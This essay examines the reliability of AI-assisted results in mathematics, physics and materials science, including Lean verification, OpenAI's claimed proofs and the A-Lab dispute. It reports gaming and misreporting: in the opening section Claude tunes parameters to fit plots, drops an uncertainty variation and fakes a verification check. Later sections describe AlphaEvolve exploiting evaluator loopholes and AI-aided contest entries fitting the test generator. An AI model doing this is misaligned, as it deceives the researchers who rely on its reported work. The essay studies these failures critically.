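Physicists rarely have a formal proof to rely on. In *Vibe physics* (2026), an account on Anthropic's website, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The usual approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He gave Claude only written instructions, and he chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself so that he could check every step.

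Within three days Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots that matched a simulation. Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree. One clue was an ln 3 term that seemed wrong. When he asked about the term, Claude replied that it had masked the problem.

An uncertainty band in a later plot was also wrong. Schwartz had asked for the standard method, which varies three parts of the calculation. Claude left out one of the variations because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The correct plot looked similar to the false one, so he could not have told them apart by eye.

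The most serious mistake was in the factorisation formula, which splits the calculation into simpler pieces. All the later results depended on it. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it, and the result looked so natural that Schwartz missed the mistake at first. He spent hours confirming where the problem was. Claude then corrected it after one short instruction to derive one of the pieces from first principles.

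He found other mistakes by asking for standard cross-checks, such as whether the improved formula, when expanded, matches the ordinary calculation term by term. Claude did not identify which checks to run, but it could do each in about five minutes once he named it, and each exposed errors. He also had to inspect the checks themselves, because some of Claude's verification documents contained coefficients that weren't in the paper. In another case, the code reproduced a known limit only because it multiplied the known answer by 1.

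Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the details. Their checks caught further errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. None of them could explain a stray log(4π), about 2.53, which the usual convention for removing infinities should have subtracted.

Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, instead of two weeks. His account is good evidence that a polished draft can be wrong in its central formula, but it covers only one calculation with a model from 2025 and can't show how many errors he missed. Terence Tao explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* why such drafts are hard to judge. A terrible mathematician usually also wrote badly and emphasised the wrong things, which warned the reader, but AI "has broken that signal".

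### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

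For a fluid of density 1, the equations can be written as

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu,

where f is the force, u the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. Anyone can write down an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite and use this equation to find the force that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too. The difficulty is to find a flow in which the terms on the right become huge but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks.

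The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, and OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, C and D. Under both, a flow can break down when an external force is allowed. C covers flows in unbounded space, and D covers flows that repeat periodically in every direction. Under statements A and B, a flow with no external force always stays smooth, and OpenAI's result doesn't settle whether that is true.

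A group of about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, reached the solution about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

The written proof is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally believed the result, largely because the Lean code had compiled, but found the paper very hard to read. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper doesn't teach us much". The paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas fit together. Gómez-Serrano has used AI in his own research, in the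 study that tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and he thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

A month later, a study published online on 6 October by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but the Lean check does not verify the 166 pages that mathematicians had been trying to understand.

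As of December 2026, the result's standing therefore depends mainly on the Lean proof. Mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but they lack a readable argument that anyone has shown to match the Lean proof.

### The Fields medallists' statement

Maynard was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a joint statement on 11 September. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they called the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". Companies want to solve famous problems to show what their models can do. They said that for mathematicians, solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

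The argument depends on how mathematicians used to absorb a new solution. As Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume* summarises it, they spent a long time discussing the solution, simplifying it and connecting it to earlier work. Its ideas could then enter textbooks and find uses in other fields. The medallists complain that companies often announce results too quickly to explain the new methods or credit the people whose work they build on. They accept that AI can speed up research, and say that whether it helps or harms the field will depend largely on the people who manage it.

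OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent mathematics advisory group to help review and share new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the medallists' statement. NPR reports that the group does not advise OpenAI on how quickly to pursue new mathematics. The response therefore addresses the complaint about explanation more directly than the complaint about speed.

### Using a result before anyone understands it

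Some mathematicians are more willing to accept results that nobody fully understands. Kevin Buzzard points out in Live Science that such results were common before AI. A paper may have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and he thinks "that's fine". In 1976, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check a very large number of cases. The theorem is true even though no person has gone through them all.

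A verified theorem can also be useful straight away. In late November 2026, researchers announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, and that mathematicians disagree about the value of proofs that no person has read in full. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof is correct, they no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and mathematicians can use them without understanding the proof.

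The Navier–Stokes result is less useful in this way, because much of what researchers wanted was the method. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related equations, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the problem would probably provide new tools for studying complicated flows. Knowing only that a certain kind of flow can break down does not provide those tools.

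Experts may still come to understand a result later, and AI may help them. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that solving open problems need not be the main use of AI, and warns against assuming that AI can't write explanations, pose problems or build theories. If AI can do these things well, it may help turn an unreadable proof into one that experts can follow.

Experts can also decide whether to accept a result without understanding its whole proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean formalisation matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They added that "we do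 not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They relied on Lean to check the reasoning and on their own expertise to judge whether it had proved the right statement.

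## Can the written rules capture every constraint?

A certificate shows that a candidate satisfies the rules as written, so relying on one assumes that the written rules include every constraint that matters. Writing down every constraint is easy for kissing numbers, because the definition fits in a sentence and a program can check a candidate using whole numbers. It is harder when a condition covers infinitely many points, when the underlying theory is unfinished, or when a statement depends on a long chain of other definitions.

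### Exploits that AlphaEvolve found

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments with AlphaEvolve, which sometimes found loopholes in a problem's set-up instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes came from evaluators that tested a condition at only a finite number of points, and others from relying on the answers of cheap language models.

Terence Tao, a member of the team, describes on his blog how AlphaEvolve exploited a numerical tolerance. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The team's first evaluator treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place.

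For example, an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 can be turned into a 12-sided polygon by replacing each corner with four vertices on a tiny arc, all within 10⁻¹² of the corner. Every vertex then has four others at a distance of 1, to within about 2 × 10⁻¹². An evaluator with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would accept this polygon, although the exact distances differ. Tao's remedy is to use exact or interval arithmetic, so that nearly equal distances no longer count as equal.

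The moving sofa problem led to a different exploit. The problem is to find the shape of largest area that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve described the motion as a list of positions, and a shape can fit at every listed position while cutting through the wall between them. If the list contained only the start and the end, a sofa of any length would pass, since it could lie along one arm of the corridor and then along the other. The team therefore rewrote the score to count only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the motion. With the new score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered Gerver's sofa, the best known shape, which has an area of about 2.2195. It also found new designs for variants of the problem, including a three-dimensional one.

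Coarse sampling causes the same problem when a function must never be negative. If an evaluator checks only multiples of 0.01, cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. One repair is to limit the function's slope. If the slope never exceeds M in size and the samples are h apart, the function can fall at most Mh/2 below the nearest sample. An evaluator can therefore rule out negative values by requiring every sample to be at least Mh/2. With a slope of up to 20 and a spacing of 0.01, the samples must be at least 0.1. The cosine has a slope of up to about 628, so its samples would have to be at least 3.14, and it fails.

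Checking a finite set of points is sometimes enough. One of the 67 problems is to find the largest constant C such that, for every non-negative function f on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, the maximum of the convolution f∗f is at least C times the square of f's integral. Any single f gives an upper limit on C. If f is 1 everywhere on the interval, its integral is 1/2 and the maximum of f∗f is also 1/2, so C is at most (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. AlphaEvolve lowered the best limit from 1.50992 to about 1.503 using step functions. When the steps have equal width, f∗f consists of straight segments between evenly spaced points, so its maximum occurs at one of those points and a program needs to check only them.

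A score that is good for searching may also be a poor test of the final answer. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score that varied smoothly with the distances worked better than counting the touching cylinders and rejecting any illegal arrangement, because the smooth score improved as the cylinders got closer to touching. But a nearly perfect smooth score shows only that the cylinders nearly touch. To claim a solution, a researcher must also prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

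### Claims that survived

The constructions of small sets containing a line in every direction survived because the team had proofs as well as scores. One of the three-dimensional constructions has

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 the formula gives 53. Counting the points directly gives 17 with first coordinate 0 and 9 for each of the other four values, and 17 + 36 = 53. For p = 7, which leaves a remainder of 3, the formula gives 128.5, which can't be a number of points. The condition on p is therefore an essential part of the claim.

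Counting points checks the formula for the size but not whether the set contains a line in every direction, which needs a separate proof. The improvement is also small, since the previous bound had the same two leading terms and an unspecified error of order p. In five dimensions, as in four, the team checked the proof by hand.

### A sound rule with too few test cases

An evaluator can state the right condition and still test too few inputs. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited a public competition for fast programs that factor a matrix A into QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is upper triangular. The rules limited how far QR could be from A and how far Q's columns could be from perpendicular and of length 1. Both limits grew with the size of the matrix. For a 32 × 32 matrix, the limit on Q was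 100 × 32 × 2⁻²³, or about 0.0004.

All five leading programs passed every official test, and the winner was 107 times as fast as the baseline. Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran them on 1,050 more cases, using the organisers' own generator and checker. The winner failed 155 of these, the others failed 46, 327, 3 and 357, and the baseline failed none.

Four of the five programs included code to recognise how the generator built its matrices and treat those matrices specially. One program checked four matrices from a batch, each 1,024 × 1,024. If they matched a construction in which some columns were nearly redundant, it factored only 768 of the 1,024 columns. Participants had used AI coding agents for some entries, and one participant described making more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. With that many attempts against a fixed set of tests, a search also optimises for features of those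 tests.

### Searching for string-theory vacua

In physics, researchers may know that a condition matters and still be unable to include it in the written rules. String theory requires ten dimensions, so six of them must be curled up too small to see. Each way of curling them up is called a vacuum, and it determines which particles and forces exist in the other four. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) discusses searches through these vacua alongside searches in knot theory.

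In 2019 Halverson, Brent Nelson and Fabian Ruehle published *Branes with Brains*, an early use of reinforcement learning for this purpose. They built the six extra dimensions from three tori and had the agent choose stacks of D6-branes, which are surfaces where strings can end. On each torus a brane follows a loop described by two whole numbers (n, m), which count how often the loop winds in each direction.

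The environment rewarded the agent for meeting several conditions:

- The charges of the branes must cancel those of fixed planes in the geometry, because field lines in a closed space have nowhere else to end.
- Certain other charges, which count only modulo 2, must also cancel.
- All the branes must preserve a common supersymmetry, a symmetry between the two basic types of particle. This restricts the shapes of the tori.
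- The resulting forces and particles should resemble those of the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics.

The number of particle families depends on how often two stacks cross. On each torus, loops (n, m) and (n′, m′) cross nm′ − mn′ times, counting direction, and multiplying the results for the three tori gives the total. Suppose one stack has windings (1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the other has (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1). They cross 1 × (−1) × (−3) = 3 times, which gives three copies of a particle, as in the Standard Model. A complete model must satisfy many such whole-number equations at once. On some tasks, the trained agent found about 200 times as many solutions as a random walker.

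The environment did not include what fixes the size of the extra dimensions. If one of the tori doubles in size, the two stacks still cross three times and the charges still cancel, so the score can't show whether the torus would keep its size. If nothing fixes the sizes, they appear in four dimensions as massless fields. These would normally carry long-range forces that nobody has observed, and could make the constants of nature vary. The environment also left out how supersymmetry breaks, the detailed particle masses and the energy of empty space.

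A "solution" is therefore a set of branes that satisfies the listed equations and has some features of the Standard Model. Anyone can check this from the winding numbers, but passing this check doesn't show that string theory allows a stable universe with those particles.

Other searches include part of what this one omits. In 2021 Sven Krippendorf, Rene Kroepsch and Marc Syvaeri used reinforcement learning to choose fluxes, which are fields threaded through the extra dimensions. In the type of model they studied, fluxes can fix the shapes of the extra dimensions, but the overall size of those dimensions depends on further quantum effects. Physicists still disagree about whether the proposed mechanisms can fix every size and also give empty space the small positive energy that astronomers infer, so nobody can yet write these requirements as a rule that every specialist would accept.

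### How often formal statements are wrong

For a formal proof, the written rules are the hypotheses and definitions in the theorem's statement. Experts make mistakes in these even when they check each other's work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 papers by hand in Lean. Each statement went through a detailed manual review before the team ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

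The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations. In 7 other cases, the formalisation exposed an assumption missing from the published paper, without which the theorem was false. The remaining 32 had no significant problems. The team corrected the mistakes before releasing the statements and has found no more since.

The rate for research mathematics in general may be higher. The team sorted 207 papers into five groups by how hard their statements would be to formalise. The easiest group, for which Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already had every definition, supplied 36 of the 50, and the two hardest supplied none.

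The gaps in the published theorems were mostly trivial. One theorem gives an upper bound on a threshold that is always positive, and the bound includes the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm and the bound are both zero, so the theorem fails. The paper omitted the condition that ℓ is at least 2. A specialist would assume this condition, but a Lean statement has to include it. If another project assumed the flawed statement as an axiom, a program searching for proofs could use the case ℓ = 1 to derive a contradiction.

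Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of formalised conjectures and solved problems, had merged 511 fixes to its statements by 2 October 2026, when it contained 3,604 statements. This ratio of about 14% isn't an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and others may contain undiscovered mistakes. *OEIS Open* (2026), which draws on an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, suggests that its conjectures have a relatively low risk of such mistakes because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations.

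AI can now formalise whole papers, but the search for a proof can make the formal statement unfaithful to the original. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to convert 20 optimisation papers into Lean projects, all of which compiled without unfinished proofs. Four experts then compared the statements with the papers, two experts per paper, and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. (The counts for individual papers add up to 497 items, 24 of them unfaithful, which gives a rate of 95.2%. The figure of 494 is the number of Lean files.) The errors were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst of them a quarter of the items were unfaithful.

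After repeated failures to prove a statement, Paper2Lean may add assumptions that its planning agent considers missing. This can restore an assumption the authors left unstated, but in one example the agents assumed key facts from the proof instead of deriving them. Lean accepts the resulting theorem because it is true, but it is not the theorem in the paper.

Proof search tends not to reveal when a statement is accidentally too weak, because the weaker statement is easier to prove than the original. A statement that is too strong is often false, so the search fails or finds a disproof. By October, Lean had accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements, so those 40 are not false as stated, but some could still be too weak.

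Some weak formal statements can be caught by proving two different answers to a problem that has only one. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, give the example of 12 sweets shared among children who get four each. There are 3 children, but one automatic translation required only a number that divides 12. Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6, which showed that the translation was wrong. This test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements produced by open-weight translation models and 1.8% of those produced by GPT-5.6 Sol. The true error rates could be higher, because the test works only if the original problem has a unique answer and the proof-search program can prove two different ones.

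### What comparator and LeanTrail check

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, checks that a project has proved a particular formal statement. Reservoir, Lean's package registry, describes how Comparator was used on OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A short, separate file states the theorem using only Mathlib. Comparator confirms that the project proves exactly that statement from the standard axioms, and replays the proof through Lean's kernel. The check doesn't depend on trusting any of the project's proof code.

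This stops a project from quietly proving an easier theorem under the same name. A mathematician can also find out what the project has proved by reading the short file and any Mathlib definitions it uses. But if the short file is wrong, comparator will accept a proof of the wrong statement. Lean's public leaderboard uses careful review to check each new problem and comparator to check the submitted solutions.

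LeanTrail addresses the question that comparator leaves open, as Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* For each definition or theorem in a paper, it finds up to 20 similar statements in the Lean project using text matching. A language model judges whether any of them is equivalent. Separately, a program traces everything the statement depends on to see whether any proof is unfinished. The model never sees this result, so it may misjudge a statement's meaning but can't turn an unfinished proof into a finished one. LeanTrail then puts the item in one of five categories:

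| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Formalized | An equivalent statement with a complete proof |
| Statement only | An equivalent statement whose proof is unfinished or of unknown status |
| Partial | A statement with a material difference, such as an extra hypothesis |
| Blueprint only | An equivalent statement in the project's written plan but not in its Lean code |
| Missing | No match |

In one project, the paper gives a bound with an absolute constant c, but the Lean version lets c depend on the other quantities. This can make a bound worthless. For example, no fixed c satisfies N² ≤ cN for every positive N, but if c can depend on N, setting c = N always works.

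Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects. It chose the right category for 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. Of the items Gemini labelled Formalized, 17.9% were not. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only about half of the items that were Formalized. There were only seven such items, so both figures are rough. The proof audit also looks only for unfinished proofs, so it would count a proof that relied on an extra axiom as complete. Venturim and colleagues advise that a person should confirm any item marked Formalized before relying on it.

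### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, each with a Lean formalisation. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one of them disproves a conjecture that Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s. Each group G has an algebra of operators L(G), called its group von Neumann algebra, which may lose some information about G. Connes conjectured that nothing is lost for ICC groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a strong rigidity condition, so that if L(G) and L(H) are the same then so are G and H. A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates.

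Two different groups can have the same algebra. The four two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if addition includes carrying (and drops any carry out of the left digit), and a different group if it doesn't. The groups differ because 01 + 01 is 10 with carrying but 00 without, so it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00 in the first group and only two in the second. Yet the algebra of any commutative group with four elements is four copies of the complex numbers, so both groups have the same algebra.

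Both groups have property (T), as all finite groups do, but they aren't ICC. If somebody formalised the conjecture without the ICC condition, Lean would accept these two groups as a counterexample, although they are irrelevant to what Connes conjectured.

OpenAI's construction uses a more elaborate form of binary carrying. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains that the construction combines a fixed group H with different commutative groups. In the basic pair, one commutative group contains elements of order four and the other doesn't. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so the combined groups also differ in this way and can't be isomorphic. But H acts in the same way on the spaces associated with the two commutative groups, considered only as measure spaces, so the combined groups have the same algebra. According to MathWorld's *Connes's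 Rigidity Conjecture*, the full claim is that there is an infinite sequence of ICC groups with property (T) that all have the same algebra, though no two are isomorphic.

The Lean project contains no unfinished proofs and uses only the three standard axioms. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calls this close to exemplary for formal verification, but reports that the result was still disputed four weeks later. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture fared differently, because mathematicians soon published a shorter version they had checked themselves.

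In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three things that such a dispute can be about: the statement that Lean checked, the theorem argued for in the audited paper, and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. A kernel check supports only the first. Someone has to compare the checked statement with the paper's theorem, and judge separately whether the theorem deserves OpenAI's description of it.

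The best outside evidence is that Zhou independently found another counterexample. He keeps both H and the commutative group fixed and changes how one acts on the other. A map sending (z, y) to (z, y + R(z)), where R is a quadratic expression in arithmetic modulo 2, matches the two actions. The map is its own inverse because 2R(z) = 0, and it preserves the measure, so the algebras match. But it generally doesn't respect addition. For example, if R(a, b) = ab, then R(1, 0) and R(0, 1) are both 0, while R(1, 1) is 1. Zhou proves separately that the groups do not match.

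Zhou had assembled a preliminary proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. He found the construction mainly with AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked the final argument himself. He used Lean only for selected parts. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a conditional formalisation of his result, meaning one that assumes some results.

If Zhou's proof is correct, Connes's original conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake. But Zhou constructs only one pair of groups, so his paper doesn't confirm OpenAI's infinite family. Both papers leave open a narrower version of the conjecture. Zhou notes that experts had come to consider the original too broad, and that Cyril Houdayer had proposed a version about lattices in certain Lie groups, the type of example that first motivated Connes.

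Sienicki and Sienicki found only one assessment of OpenAI's Connes proof among the 18 reports they examined. The assessment describes the main construction as sound, and its comments are mainly about notation and exposition. Zhou describes OpenAI's construction without objecting to it, but he wasn't refereeing it. He thanks Houdayer and two other professors for comments on his own paper, but this doesn't show that they endorse either proof. None of this is a verdict from operator-algebra specialists on OpenAI's stronger theorem.

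Objections to a proof can also be mistaken. A reviewer of another of the ten results reported an apparently serious error in a condition on a probability. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after seeing the original.

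### Reducing the risk

The most direct safeguard is to search deliberately for invalid candidates that score well, then fix each loophole this exposes before trusting the evaluator. For formal statements, Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to test special cases and look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs. If the published proof takes a hundred pages and an AI finds one that takes ten lines, the formal statement is probably wrong.

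Checking the winning candidate with a slower, more trusted evaluator also helps. Ansh Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find structures for proofs in complexity theory, and checking each structure took a lot of computation. They had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program, in some cases by a factor of 10,000, but confirmed the final structures with the original brute-force method, so a bug in the fast version could have wasted search time but not produced a false result.

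Formalisers can test their definitions with sanity lemmas, which are simple facts that must hold if a definition is right. For property (T), they could prove that every finite group has it and that the integers under addition do not. For ICC, they could prove that no finite group qualifies. A definition that passes these tests may still be wrong in cases the lemmas don't cover.

Another test is to relax one assumption at a time. Without the ICC condition, the two groups of four elements should refute Connes's conjecture. If they don't, something else in the statement is excluding them, and its author needs to find out what. If a proof still works without a hypothesis that experts know to be necessary, the statement is probably weaker than intended. For a simulator, the equivalent test is to add one omitted effect at a time and see whether the ranking of designs changes.

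None of the error rates reported so far shows how many mistakes remain, since each includes only mistakes that somebody found. Two independent audits could give an estimate. Suppose one finds 10 faulty statements, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second audit found 4 of the first audit's 10, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the faulty statements, there are about 8/0.4 = 20 in total. Together the audits found 14, so about six remain. This estimate is too low if both audits tend to miss the same mistakes.

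Repeating this for different subjects, and after each round of corrections, would directly test the certificate view's main assumption. If the estimated number of remaining mistakes fell to nearly zero for problems about whole numbers but not for those about operator algebras, a certificate would be enough for the whole-number problems, but someone would still need to judge what the operator-algebra statements mean.

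## Does success on known cases carry over to new ones?

A test on known cases is evidence about a new candidate only if the candidate resembles those cases. A search for new results tends to break this condition. It rejects known results, so the candidates it keeps are, on average, less like the cases used to check the evaluator than the ones it rejects.

Suppose an evaluator accepts every good candidate, but also accepts 1% of the bad ones near known cases and 20% of the bad ones far from them. If 50 in every 1,000 candidates are good, then near known cases it accepts those 50 and about 10 bad ones, so about 84% of what it accepts is good. Far from known cases, it accepts 50 good candidates and 190 bad ones, so about 21% is good. A researcher who had tested the evaluator only on known cases would expect 84% there too.

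An evaluator can also reject good candidates because they are unfamiliar. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a model trained on published papers learns the consensus of the field. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which is impossible for a crystal whose structure repeats. His material was ordered but did not repeat, and he later won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. They don't extend the argument to mathematics, where a proof assistant can confirm or reject a result within seconds.

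### How A-Lab chose and identified its compounds

The best-documented dispute about moving from known cases to new ones concerns A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley. In November 2023 its team, which included Google DeepMind researchers, reported making 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, selected the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals and their energies, computed with density functional theory, a standard approximation in quantum chemistry. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. The team picked compounds that were stable or very nearly stable, cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind, and excluded any that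 would react with air.

Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses then proposed recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between the layers, so each compound produces a characteristic set of peaks. Two machine-learning models identified compounds that could have produced the peaks. A program then estimated how much of each compound was present by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts model crystal structures until their calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target made up less than half of the sample, A-Lab tried other recipes.

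The identification models had learned from crystals that people had made and measured. A-Lab had no measurements of its targets, so it had to identify them using patterns simulated from their computed structures. Any error in a computed structure would therefore also affect the test of whether A-Lab had made that material.

Some of the computed energies were also wrong, and a wrong energy for a known compound can make a different compound look stable. The calculations put LaMnO₃, which chemists have often made, far above the threshold for stability. This error made La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look stable, and A-Lab tried to make it. Every attempt yielded LaMnO₃ instead. Checking the calculations against LaMnO₃ beforehand would have exposed the error.

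### Atoms that share a site

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that disorder was a more common problem. In many crystals, two elements occupy the same set of positions at random. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a mixed crystal in which each metal position holds either sodium or potassium. Standard calculations need a definite atom at every position, so the Materials Project represents such a material by an ordered arrangement. The ordered version usually has lower symmetry, and a database can list it as a separate compound that nobody has made.

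One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how diffraction can distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure as table salt, and they mix in any proportion. The Materials Project predicted a crystal in which the magnesium and nickel atoms alternate in a regular pattern. That pattern would produce extra diffraction peaks, including one near 21.1°, but the measured data have no peak there.

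The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms for magnesium oxide, 4.172 for nickel oxide and 4.203 for A-Lab's sample. If the size changes in proportion to the composition, the share of nickel is (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172), or about 26%, close to the 25% in the recipe. Chemists had studied these mixtures for years.

X-rays can't always distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. How strongly an atom scatters them depends on its number of electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. Five of A-Lab's compounds were lead–antimony oxides related to the pigment Naples yellow. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have distinguished order from disorder lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's measurements began at 10°.

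Leeman and colleagues examined 43 compounds, comprising the original 41 and two that the team had made by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. A-Lab's own analysis classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of those:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit to the diffraction pattern was very poor | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
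| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already in the literature | 3 |

They concluded that A-Lab had made only three of its targets as predicted and that other chemists had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so by their count A-Lab had discovered nothing new.

They reconstructed the data for their reanalysis from published graphs, which lost some precision, and they say that others could improve on their fits. They argue that a known material is the better explanation when it fits the data as well as a new one does, not that the ordered compounds are impossible to make.

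### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the team's leaders, responded to the early criticism on LinkedIn in December 2023, posting further data that he said confirmed the syntheses (Chemistry World, 2024). He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, called the approach worthy of high-level publication. She also thought a knowledgeable person would have to identify the products until AI systems learned to handle shared sites.

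In January 2026, *Nature* published a correction to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because their training data had included it by mistake. They then reanalysed the patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. The result is now 36 out of 57 (63%) instead of 41 out of 58. The corrected title has "inorganic" in place of "novel", and the abstract now refers to autonomous materials "synthesis" instead of "discovery".

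Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the definition of success. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version, because their calculations can't represent the disordered one. By that definition, a random mixture of magnesium and nickel can count as Mg₃NiO₄, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material.

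But the two groups also interpret some of the data differently. Szymanski and colleagues say that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target compound, whereas Leeman and colleagues matched most of the patterns to known compounds. Reviewers assessed the new analysis before *Nature* published the correction, which makes the analysis somewhat more credible. The correction doesn't specify how many of the 36 compounds are new to science, so little of the original claim of discovery remains.

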